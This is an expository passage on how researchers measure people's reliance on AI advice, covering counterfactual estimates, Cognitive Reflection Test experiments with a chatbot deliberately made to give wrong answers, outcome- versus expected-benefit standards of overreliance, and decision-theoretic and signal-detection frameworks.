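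Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, modelled how an AI's recommendation changes people's decisions. They first used unaided decisions about whether patients had diabetes to estimate how much weight people give to each piece of information about a patient. In the model, the AI's recommendation then shifts these weights towards its answer if the person trusts the AI, and towards the opposite answer if they distrust it. When people answer before seeing the recommendation, the model also allows the AI's agreement to make those who distrust it less confident. The model predicted final decisions better than the others they tested. This is useful support, but a model can predict final decisions well and still be wrong about what people would have decided without the AI.

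McLaughlin and Spiess approach the problem by asking what a person would decide in the same case under each possible recommendation. Statisticians call such hypothetical results *potential outcomes*. For a manager who is considering an applicant, there are four response types:

| Response type | Decision if told "don't hire" | Decision with no recommendation | Decision if told "hire" |
|---|---|---|---|
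| Ignore | Own decision | Own decision | Own decision |
| Comply | Don't hire | Own decision | Hire |
| Defy | Hire | Own decision | Don't hire |
| Change | Opposite of own decision | Own decision | Opposite of own decision |

A type describes one person's response in one case, so a manager may comply for one applicant and ignore the advice for the next. When the AI recommends hiring and the manager hires, she might have hired anyway, or she may have complied against her own inclination. McLaughlin and Spiess usually rule out the last two types with a *monotonicity* assumption, which states that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the recommended choice. This seems reasonable for a system that people regard as competent, but less so for one they resent.

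### What random assignment reveals

Estimating reliance from the court trial required no assumptions about difficulty, ability or the spread of errors. The trial randomly assigned which hearings came with a recommendation, so the two groups of cases should otherwise differ only by chance, and the decisions made without a recommendation provide the baseline. Shared lures don't bias the estimate, because the baseline already includes their effect.

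What the comparison measures is net movement, the share of decisions that move towards the recommendation minus the share that move away. In the 100-task example, a net gain of 21 matches could mean 21 switches to the AI's answer and none away from it, or 31 and ten. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, show how far this uncertainty extends. Without the monotonicity assumption, and provided that agreement has risen, the true switching rate can lie anywhere in the range

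$$\frac{A-B}{1-B} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \min\left(\frac{A}{1-B},\,1\right)$$

The range is 50% to 100% for the example and 19% to 100% for the judge. At the upper end in the example, the person would adopt the AI's answer in all 42 disagreements and abandon 21 of the 58 answers that already matched. Behaviour near the upper end would be very odd, so the lower figure is probably much closer to the truth in both cases, but the data alone can't prove it.

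Random assignment also can't show which individual decisions changed, or whether somebody who already agrees with the AI would have followed the opposite advice. Randomising the recommendation itself would help with the second question. Under monotonicity, meaning that no manager would hire only when told not to, the share who comply is the share who hire when told to minus the share who hire when told not to. But random advice is unreliable, and users who noticed this would have good reason to stop following it.

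People's responses to a recommendation can depend on the system's whole pattern of advice. For example, a recommendation to hire means little if the system recommends everybody. An estimate of reliance on one AI system therefore applies to another only if people would respond to both in the same way, a condition McLaughlin and Spiess call *invariance*.

Their own experiment gives an idea of how much the system matters. In it, 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions about invented applicants of five personality types. Two of the algorithms gave a recommendation for every applicant and disagreed on only one type. People's decisions matched the first algorithm's advice 80% of the time and the second's 74%. A control group with no algorithm made decisions that would have matched that advice about 60% and 53% of the time. Correcting for these baselines gives switching rates of about 50% and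 45%. More than half of the gap in agreement comes from the different baselines, and the remaining difference in switching is little more than sampling error could produce.

Random assignment can also give a misleading estimate if seeing recommendations in some cases changes how a person decides the others. In the court trial, the judge saw recommendations in some hearings but not in others. If the judge had learned the system's standards and applied them in every hearing, agreement would have risen in the hearings without recommendations, and the estimate of 19% would be too low. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests to make this less likely.

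When researchers know the right answers, they can apply the correction separately to right and wrong advice. In the 100-task example, the AI is right on 90 tasks. Unaided answers match the AI's on 60% of these and final answers on 80%, so the switching rate is 50%. On the ten tasks the AI gets wrong, the figures are 40% and 70%, and the rate is again 50%. With enough tasks, researchers could find that this person doesn't distinguish right advice from wrong, without ever asking them to answer first.

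The court can't make this calculation, because a judge who requires cash bail never learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that researchers can still estimate whether recommendations change the judge's error rate by randomly assigning which cases include them. The unknown share of people who would have missed court or reoffended after release on a signature bond is the same in cases with and without recommendations, apart from chance, so it cancels out in the comparison. They found no significant difference in errors, even though the recommendations had changed some of the judge's decisions.

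## What happens when the AI gives the wrong answer that people find intuitive?

It is especially hard to tell reliance on an AI from shared intuition when the AI makes a mistake that many people would also make without it. The Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which psychologists use to measure whether people question their first thought, consists of questions that invite such mistakes. The best-known question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents. The intuitive answer, 10 cents, is wrong because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

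Byrd's *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* discusses 59 studies of the problem by Meyer and Frederick, with over 73,000 participants. Even when the researchers told online participants that 10 cents was wrong, nearly half still gave that answer. An AI that answers "10 cents" will therefore match many people who never see its answer.

### A chatbot with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people seven reworded CRT questions. One group of 121 worked alone. The other 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o on each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the intuitive error, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation. Everyone typed their own final answer.

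| | No AI | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Questions on which people consulted the chatbot | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer after consulting it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

Shaw and Nave call this pattern *cognitive surrender*, which they define as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which a person uses a tool for a limited task, such as a calculator for arithmetic, but still directs the reasoning.

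### How many answers did the wrong advice change?

When the chatbot was wrong, people consulted it and followed its answer about 42% of the time (0.528 × 0.798). They answered these questions wrongly only 14.3 percentage points more often than the group without AI. If they would otherwise have been right every time they followed the chatbot, the increase would have been 42 points. The simplest estimate is that people who followed it would have been right on their own in about 34% of cases (14.3/42.1) and wrong in the other 66%.

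This estimate assumes that wrong advice made no difference to the people who rejected it. But some of them may have found the right answer only because the chatbot's answer looked odd and made them reconsider. Their gains would then offset some of the followers' losses, making those losses look smaller. Others may have switched from the right answer to a wrong answer other than the chatbot's. Across Shaw and Nave's three studies, people who rejected wrong advice answered correctly about three-quarters of the time. If that was also true in the first study, the share of followers who would have been wrong anyway could be anywhere from 48% to 73%.

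People chose when to consult the chatbot, but they don't seem to have used it mainly on questions they would have got wrong. The published figures imply that they got about 48% of questions right when they didn't consult it, close to the 46% in the group without AI.

A follower who would have been wrong anyway might still have given a different wrong answer. The body of Shaw and Nave's paper reports how often the group without AI was right, but not how many of its mistakes were the intuitive ones. Other results give a rough idea. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) reports that on one version of the CRT, 41.1% of people's answers were intuitive errors and 22.8% were other errors, so about 64% of the errors were intuitive. For a different set of 150 CRT questions, *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) gives a figure of 55% for intuitive answers. That is slightly more than all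 the errors in Shaw and Nave's unaided group, so the rate clearly varies between sets of questions. With the 64% share, the followers divide as follows:

| What followers would have answered alone | Per 100 questions with wrong advice |
|---|---|
| The right answer | 14 |
| The same intuitive error | 18 |
| A different wrong answer | 10 |
| Total | 42 |

By this estimate, the chatbot changed 24 of the 42 answers. If every error people made unaided was the intuitive wrong answer, it changed only 14. Many of the matches with correct advice would also have occurred without it. People consulted the chatbot and followed its correct answer on about 50% of questions, but accuracy rose by only 25 percentage points.

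### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second study, 485 people could use the chatbot on every question except one, and about half had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the question without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others. People who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%), so the limit mainly seems to have made the questions harder.

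Shaw and Nave also conclude that correct AI advice reduces the effect of time pressure, but their pooled results show no sign of this. Across all participants, the time limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both without AI and when the AI was correct. The effect did differ by how often people used the chatbot. When its advice was correct, the time limit lowered accuracy by about 9 points among frequent users and about 17 points among people who used it once or never. But participants chose how often to use it, so this difference may not be due to the advice.

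The third study had 450 participants. Shaw and Nave gave about half of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each question whether they had been right.

| | No AI | AI correct | AI wrong | Accuracy lost with wrong AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 11.7 points |
| Payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 18.7 points |

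With payment and feedback, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 42% of its wrong answers instead of 20% and followed slightly more of its correct ones, so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong. But unaided accuracy rose even more than accuracy with wrong advice. The gap between the two, which measures how much the chatbot's errors lowered accuracy, grew from 11.7 to 18.7 points. This increase is within sampling error, but it shows why the rate at which people reject wrong advice is a poor measure of the damage it does.

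### Errors that fewer people would make alone

Other experiments use AI errors that are less intuitive. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* asked about visual details in films, such as a character's hairstyle or the colour of a turtle, which the AI almost always got wrong. These questions weren't designed around a tempting mistake, though some of the AI's answers may still have matched people's guesses, since green is an obvious guess for a turtle. Among participants with no money at stake, access to the AI reduced correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%.

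These people lost about two-thirds of the right answers they would have given alone, compared with less than a third in Shaw and Nave's first study. Much of the difference comes from how often people asked for advice. In the two film experiments that report this rate for people without money at stake, they consulted the AI on 91% and 88% of questions. If those who consulted it would otherwise have been as accurate as everyone else, they lost about 70% of their right answers to wrong advice on the film questions and 59% on the CRT questions. The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but they give no sign that people are especially likely to abandon a right answer for an intuitive wrong one. An intuitive error is different because it matches the answer many people would have given without the AI.

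A cleaner test could use ordinary versions of CRT questions, in which the intuitive answer is correct. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* used such versions to test an AI system. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, the ball does cost 10 cents. Few people would answer "5 cents" on their own, so if a chatbot gave that answer, nearly everyone who matched it would have answered differently without it. Researchers could then compare how often people followed this error with how often they followed the intuitive one.

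Another approach is to have the AI argue against the answer a person has already given. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, first had 123 students answer 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer. After each discussion, they learned the correct answer. On the fifth question, which was one the student had felt unsure about, the AI always argued against the student's answer.

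On this last question, 79% of students switched, including 82% of those whose first answer had been right. Unsure people may change their minds anyway, so Jones and colleagues estimated from the students' confidence that about 40% would have switched by chance. After correcting for this, the AI appears to have changed roughly 65% of the answers that would otherwise have stayed the same. Of the students who had just seen the AI argue for four wrong answers in a row, 61% still switched.

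These students had already answered the question, and their conversations with the AI averaged 1.2 minutes and six messages. Some students probably followed the AI because its arguments convinced them, rather than copying its answer without thinking.

The results also help explain the improvement in Shaw and Nave's third study, which combined payment with feedback. Jones and colleagues report that, across all their experiments, people with feedback followed a consistently right AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which AI to believe. These figures include some experiments that ended with a question people felt sure about. In the film experiments, payment alone raised accuracy with AI advice by only five to seven percentage points, to between 14% and 17%, still well below the roughly 27%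 or more achieved without AI.

### Deferring without changing the answer

Comparing people who used an AI with an unaided group shows how much the AI changed their answers, but not whether they thought about the questions. Someone who would have said "10 cents" alone might paste the question into a chatbot without reading it and copy "10 cents" from the reply. The AI didn't change this person's answer, but they did no reasoning. Similarly, someone who copied all 100 of the AI's answers in the 100-task example would change only 42 of their own. The comparison is useful to a hospital that wants to know how many diagnoses a faulty system would change, but a teacher who wants to know whether students are learning needs to know how they reached their answers.

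Shaw and Nave define surrender by how a person reaches an answer, but they measure it by the answer itself. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it in 73.2% of cases, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. In 19.7%, people rejected its answer and gave the right one, which counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected its answer but gave another wrong one. By this measure, a person who carefully works out the wrong answer "10 cents", asks the chatbot to check it and gets the same answer counts as surrendering. A person who already knows the right answer and dismisses the chatbot's counts as offloading, even though they left none of the reasoning to the chatbot.

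The measure also depends on how well people can solve the questions. Shaw and Nave report that time pressure increased surrender relative to offloading, but the share of cases counted as surrender rose by only about four percentage points. The larger change was that fewer of the people who rejected wrong advice found the right answer. People with higher fluid intelligence surrendered less by this measure, perhaps partly because they more often had the right answer themselves.

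In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave adds that people who surrender don't recognise that they have handed over the decision. Neither their accuracy nor how often they follow the AI can show whether this is true. The article also accepts that deferring can be rational when the AI is more accurate. AI is now often more accurate than people on CRT questions. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the intuitive error only once in 2,400 responses, even though the researchers had it play different people. Someone who copied its answers without reading them would almost never make that error.

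### Evidence of how people reached their answers

Copying an answer within seconds suggests little checking, but the person may have done their thinking earlier. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) therefore divides the time people spend into writing prompts, waiting for the AI and working after its response. Some participants asked to summarise a satirical article wrote a short version themselves and had the AI expand it. They had done most of the work before the AI replied, so a quick finish would be weak evidence of how much they had thought. Even without AI, the time people take over CRT questions is only weakly related to whether they get them right.

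Response times are more informative when they change in some settings but not others. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that students spent less and less time on maths problems over eleven quarters and retained less of what they had studied. The time fell mainly on problems that were easy to copy into an AI system, and it didn't fall when someone supervised the students. This is good evidence that AI replaced some of the students' own work, though it doesn't show which answers they copied.

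Chat logs show only what people typed. "Is it 10 cents?" suggests that a person has already formed a view, but someone who just pastes in the question may also have thought about it first. Records of what people do with the reply can be misleading too. In the writing experiment *Borrowed or kept?*, people who adopted more of the AI's text later reasoned worse without it. But the researchers had told some participants to adopt the text and others to write down their own position first, so the records mostly showed which instructions people had received. The paper warns against treating these records as independent evidence.

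The comparison between the assigned groups is stronger. Twenty minutes after the writing session, people who had followed instructions to adopt the AI's text reasoned worse without help than people who had never used it, but those who had first committed to their own position did not. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) also took the AI away. In its second experiment, 349 people could use GPT-5 while solving 11 fraction problems, then had to solve three more without it. Another 318 worked without AI throughout, but had a sidebar of solutions they had already seen so that both groups had one. People who had used the AI gave up more readily and performed worse without it. A similar test would suit the CRT, since someone who understands why the ball costs 5 cents should be able to solve a reworded version alone.

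Confidence is harder to interpret. In Shaw and Nave's first study, average confidence was 77% among people with access to the chatbot and 65% among those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. In the third study, people were about equally confident after right and wrong advice. Some may have become more confident in a wrong answer because they trusted the chatbot without checking it, and others because they had already made the intuitive error themselves and took the chatbot's agreement as confirmation.

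Recording people as they think aloud gives more direct evidence, because it can show whether somebody works through a chatbot's explanation or just copies its conclusion. Byrd reports that in his team's recordings of people working alone, between about 20% and 80% of correct answers to reflection tests came without reflection, with the highest rates on the bat-and-ball question. A group without AI therefore shows what people would answer unaided, but researchers can't assume that everyone in it thought carefully. Thinking aloud may also make people reason more carefully than usual, so recordings could underestimate how often chatbot users copy answers without thinking.

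## When is following the AI a mistake?

Shaw and Nave's chatbot had hidden instructions that made it wrong about half the time. Ordinary chatbots now rarely get such questions wrong, so someone who expected this one to be as reliable had good reason to follow it, but still ended up with wrong answers. Whether that person relied on it too much depends on whether reliance is judged by how decisions turned out or by what the person could reasonably expect.

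### Outcome and expected benefit

Raees and Papangelis judge reliance by its outcome: people overrely when they accept wrong advice and underrely when they reject right advice. Reliance can also be judged by its expected benefit, and by that standard it is reasonable to follow an AI that is more likely to be right, even when it is wrong. Researchers often mix the two standards. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines overreliance as relying on language models beyond their "warranted capabilities", which concerns expected benefit, but also includes accepting incorrect outputs, which concerns outcomes.

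*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the two standards *outcome-graded* and *strategy-graded* reliance, and argues for the second. Fok and Weld point out that nobody can apply an outcome standard at the time of the decision. A patient who goes to the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky result did not choose badly. They also imagine two identical loan applications. An AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. Under the outcome-graded standard, the bank was right to follow the AI in one case and wrong in the other, although it had no way to tell the applications apart.

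In their most extreme example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person follows the AI on 100,000 tasks, about one case will count as overreliance under an outcome standard. If the same person answered all the tasks alone, there would be no overreliance but about 40,000 mistakes.

A team can also get a top score under an outcome standard and still perform poorly. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 categories. Alone, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. Both use an AI that is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let them recognise every right answer. They accept those answers and otherwise decide for themselves, so their reliance is close to perfect by outcome, yet one ends up 82% accurate and the other 55%.

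Judging by expected benefit also requires deciding what information the expectation should use. A person who knows only that the AI has been more accurate in the past should always defer to it, but someone who can recognise unusual cases may do better. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers, who usually leave exposure to the camera but override it in snow, where they know it goes wrong. Following the same answer may therefore be reasonable for a novice but careless for an expert who should have recognised the case as unusual. The AI's answer can also help a person decide whether to follow it. If a system rarely raises false alarms, it makes sense to accept its positive results and check only the negative ones.

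People may also be mistaken about how good the AI is. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models workers who decide whether to hand a task to an AI that succeeds 65% of the time. Workers who believe the figure is 70% are more likely to delegate too much than workers who know the true figure. Those who believe it is 60% are less likely to do so, but they also miss some of the benefits of delegating. Workers in either group may be acting sensibly on what they believe. To find out whether their level of reliance leads to worse results, a researcher has to use the AI's actual accuracy and treat the mistaken belief as a possible cause.

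Following the AI can be rational for a reviewer but bad for the employer. The reviewer in the first section would get 85% of cases right alone, but had reason to accept the answers of an 80% accurate AI because solving a case cost 20 cents of effort. The employer then gets five fewer right answers in every 100. *When Thinking Pays Off* calls this overreliance and attributes it to the incentives. In its model, a bonus for solving a case correctly without the AI removes the problem if it equals the cost of the effort divided by the person's chance of success. For this reviewer, that is 20/0.85, or about 24 cents.

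The paper also tested bonuses on 180 people who classified 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned six pence for every right answer. A second earned three pence, plus three more if they solved the image themselves. A third earned three pence, plus a six-pence bonus available only when the AI's confidence was low. Limiting the bonus to those images reduced overreliance and raised accuracy. When the bonus was available on every image, people pursued the extra money at the expense of accuracy, possibly because it also rewarded them for ignoring the AI when it was probably right.

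### Accountability and rare, costly errors

The best argument for judging by outcome is that someone is accountable for the result. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up. Even if the model was usually reliable, that would have been little comfort to the court or the client.

These lawyers' reliance on the AI was also a mistake under an expected-benefit standard, as long as the standard counts the time spent checking and the harm from errors. Looking up six cases takes a few minutes, and filing invented ones can ruin a case. But the mistake might not be identifiable under Fok and Weld's rule of relying on the party most likely to be right, because a lawyer citing cases from memory might be no more accurate than the model. The relevant comparison is between using the model's citations unchecked and checking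 them.

The more accurate judge can be the worse one to follow when some errors do more harm than others. Suppose an AI is right on 95 of 100 brain scans and a doctor is right on 90. The AI's five errors are all missed bleeds, the doctor's ten are all false alarms, and a missed bleed does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm. The AI's errors then do ten times as much harm in total as the doctor's.

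An outcome standard is also much easier to apply. A hospital that counts accepted errors needs only the recommendations, the decisions and the correct diagnoses, and doesn't have to estimate what each doctor could have expected. The count helps the hospital decide whether a system is safe to keep, since an error that nobody could have caught still harms the patient, but it is much less useful for judging whether a particular doctor acted badly.

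Mock jurors seem to consider procedure as well as outcome. In a study described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a radiologist who saw no bleeding in a brain scan that an AI had flagged as abnormal. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with about 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The radiologist reached the same conclusion in both versions, so the difference must come from the procedure.

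Expectations also matter to jurors. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that Baird and colleagues found people blamed a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it, but less so if they also learned the AI's error rates. An alarm is weaker evidence when the system often raises false ones, and people apparently took this into account.

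The law may nevertheless give doctors a reason to follow an AI against their better judgement. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, describe American experiments in which lay jurors were more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns that doctors could be liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a right one. It advises them to record why they accepted or rejected the advice, giving reasons other than that it came from the system. A court could then consider what the doctor had reason to expect, which it couldn't learn from the outcome alone.

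### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman turn the expected-benefit standard into a measurement. For each task, they ask whether an ideally rational decision-maker would choose the person's own answer or the AI's. Their *reliance level* is the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. In the 100-task example, it is 50%.

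They then compare four scores:

| Score | How the decision-maker chooses | Right answers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rational baseline | Always follows the same party, whichever is better overall | 90 |
| Rational benchmark | Picks the better answer on each task, using all the information available | 96 |
| Benchmark at the observed reliance level | Picks as well as possible, but follows the AI in exactly 50% of disagreements | 81 |
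| Observed performance | Makes the person's actual choices | 75 |

The benchmark is 96 if the decision-maker always knows who is right, because they then miss only the four tasks that both parties get wrong. At the observed reliance level, the decision-maker does best by making all 21 switches on tasks where the AI is right and keeping all six right answers where the AI is wrong. Including the 54 tasks that both parties get right, the total is 54 + 21 + 6 = 81.

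The person falls 21 points short of the benchmark. Of these, 15 points (96 − 81) are *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too much or too little, and 6 points (81 − 75) are *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it on the wrong tasks. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by Δ, the difference between the benchmark and the baseline, which is how much a rational decision-maker could gain from having both answers. Here Δ is 6 points, so the results are 2.5 for reliance loss and 1 for discrimination loss.

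The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 36 of the 42 disagreements, or 86%, so a person who follows it in only 50% is underrelying. Yet a simple count by outcome makes the same person appear to overrely, because they end up with seven of the AI's ten wrong answers (70%) and reject only 18 of its 90 right ones (20%). Guo and colleagues point to this contradiction in published work. Teams that do worse than the AI alone seem to need to rely on it more, but researchers who look for the source of the loss often find people accepting wrong advice.

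Outcome counts also treat all mistakes alike. Following an AI that had a 49% chance of being right when the person had a 51% chance is hardly a mistake, but following it at 10% against 90% is a serious one. Guo and colleagues measure losses in points or money instead of counting wrong choices, so a wrong choice between nearly equal options adds almost no loss. If the person and the AI were both guessing, every level of reliance would do equally well, so there would be no reliance loss.

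### Why the benchmark is an upper bound

By definition, nobody who chooses between the two answers can be expected to beat the rational benchmark. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) describes it as a theoretical upper bound. Even a rational decision-maker usually could not reach the figure of 96, because reaching it would require something in every task to reveal who is right.

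Suppose instead that the decision-maker can recognise ten of the 42 disagreements as unusual. On those ten, the person is right six times and the AI four times, while the AI is right on the other 32. The rational choice is to follow the AI only on the 32, for a score of 54 + 32 + 6 = 92. If nothing distinguishes any disagreement from the others, the rational choice is to follow the AI every time, for a score of 90.

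| What the decision-maker can recognise | Ideal reliance level | Benchmark | Benchmark at 50% reliance | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is right on every task | 86% | 96 | 81 | 15 points (2.5Δ) | 6 points (1Δ) |
| Ten unusual disagreements | 76% | 92 | 81 | 11 points (5.5Δ) | 6 points (3Δ) |
| Nothing | 100% | 90 | 75 | 15 points | 0 points |

The person behaves the same way in every row. In the last row, even an ideal decision-maker limited to following the AI half the time would have to pick those tasks at random, so the person loses nothing through poor discrimination. The losses in that row can't be given in units of Δ, because Δ is zero. When Δ is small, as in the middle row, modest losses look very large in these units, so using them alone to compare two experiments can be misleading.

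In real experiments, every case may look different. If researchers treat the recorded outcomes as everything there is to know, their simulated decision-maker learns who was right in each case, and the benchmark comes out too high. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a lower bound by grouping similar cases and finding whether the person or the AI did better in each group. They use held-out data to check that the groups aren't so small that the pattern is due to chance. The true benchmark should lie between the two estimates.

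### Three experiments, reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In the first, Lai and Tan had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with different kinds of help from an AI. On their own, people do only slightly better than guessing on these reviews, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Lai and Tan reported that people did better and accepted more of the AI's predictions when it gave them more information.

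In the reanalysis, people did worse than the AI alone in nearly every comparison, and the rational benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. Even an ideal decision-maker would therefore have gained little from the human answers, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI do better together. Higher accuracy also could not show better judgement, because even a bad explanation could raise accuracy by making people accept more of the AI's answers.

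The framework did reveal one difference between showing people the AI's overall accuracy and showing them a heatmap of influential words. Reliance losses were similar, but people who saw the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell where the AI was better than they were. This is a little puzzling, since the figure was the same for every review. Perhaps it led people to weigh the AI's answer against their own confidence in each case.

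The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used four-option logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people, and people with the AI's help did better than either alone. Adding explanations did not clearly help further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied on the AI too much when it gave explanations, because explanations raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

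People did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker, but this accounted for very little of their shortfall. Nearly all of it was discrimination loss, meaning that they accepted the AI's answer on the wrong questions. Following the AI too often may have done little harm partly because, with four options, a person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, and switching from one wrong answer to another makes no difference. A warning to trust the AI less would therefore have done little for these people, while help in recognising which of its answers were doubtful could have improved their decisions a lot.

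The size of the discrimination loss is less certain because the main analysis used the benchmark that is too high. This can exaggerate how poorly people discriminated given the information they had. When Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with grouped cases, discrimination was still the main source of loss.

In the third experiment, the earlier study by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. The study found no clear difference between people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction and people who saw it from the start. In the reanalysis, the group that answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss, so answering first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without helping people choose when to rely on the AI. The other group never gave unaided answers, so its losses depend on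 an estimate of what those answers would have been.

### Signal detection

*Signal detection theory* is another way to separate how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it. Psychologists first used it to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone against noise. Berger and colleagues treat right advice as the signal and wrong advice as the noise. Among cases where the person and the AI disagree, the *hit rate* $H$ is the share of right advice that the person adopts, and the *false alarm rate* $F$ is the share of wrong advice they adopt.

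In the model, each disagreement gives the person some impression of how likely the AI is to be right. Impressions of right and wrong advice form two overlapping bell curves of the same width, and the person follows the AI whenever the impression is above a threshold. The *sensitivity* $d'$ is the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in standard deviations. The *response bias* $c$ is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. A positive $c$ means that the person is generally reluctant to follow advice, and a negative $c$ means that they are generally willing. The formulas are

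$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$.

In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, $H$ was 34% and $F$ was 20%. Since $z(0.34)$ is about −0.41 and $z(0.20)$ about −0.84,

$$d' = -0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43 \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}(-0.41 - 0.84) \approx 0.63$$

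A $d'$ of 0.43 is low. Given one piece of right advice and one piece of wrong advice, a person with this sensitivity would pick the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The positive $c$ shows that people also leaned strongly towards their own answers. The person in the 100-task example adopts half of the right advice and half of the wrong advice, so both $d'$ and $c$ are zero.

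Separating sensitivity ($d'$) from the criterion ($c$) helps in judging attempts to help people. The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shifted $c$ and left $d'$ about the same, which is enough to raise appropriate reliance scores if most of the advice is right. In the hotel experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, highlighting influential words raised $d'$ from about 0.04 to 0.23 and lowered $c$ from 0.56 to 0.39. Sensitivity was still very low, though both changes look like improvements.

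*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement can hide such shifts. It applies the theory to the decision itself rather than to following advice, so $c$ is how much evidence people want before saying "yes". Systems that help people weigh hypotheses left this threshold close to where it was without AI.

### How willing should people be to follow?

The best threshold depends on how many disagreements the AI gets right, $n_{AI}$, and how many the person gets right, $n_H$. It also depends on $k$, the cost of giving up a right answer relative to the benefit of gaining one. A rational person lowers the threshold until the next piece of advice they would accept is as likely to hurt as to help, after allowing for these costs. This happens at

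$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{k\,n_H}{n_{AI}}$$

If there are two options, errors are independent and costs are equal, this becomes the person's log-odds of being right minus the AI's, divided by $d'$. The best bias is therefore zero when the two are equally accurate, and it moves further from zero as the gap in competence grows. For a person who is right 60% of the time:

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements the AI gets right | Best $c$ if $d'$ = 0.43 | Right / wrong advice adopted | Best $c$ if $d'$ = 1.5 | Right / wrong advice adopted |
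|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 0.94 | 23% / 12% | 0.27 | 68% / 15% |
| 60% | 50% | 0 | 59% / 41% | 0 | 77% / 23% |
| 70% | 61% | −1.03 | 89% / 79% | −0.29 | 85% / 32% |
| 90% | 86% | −4.17 | Nearly 100% / nearly 100% | −1.19 | 97% / 67% |

People who can barely tell right advice from wrong should decide whether to follow an AI almost entirely by the gap in competence. For someone with a $d'$ of 0.43 and a 90% accurate AI, the best policy is to follow the AI practically every time, even when it is wrong. Someone with a $d'$ of 1.5 should still adopt two-thirds of the wrong advice, because a higher threshold for accepting advice would also make them reject too many right answers. An outcome standard would count each wrong answer they adopt as a mistake, even though they are following the best available policy.

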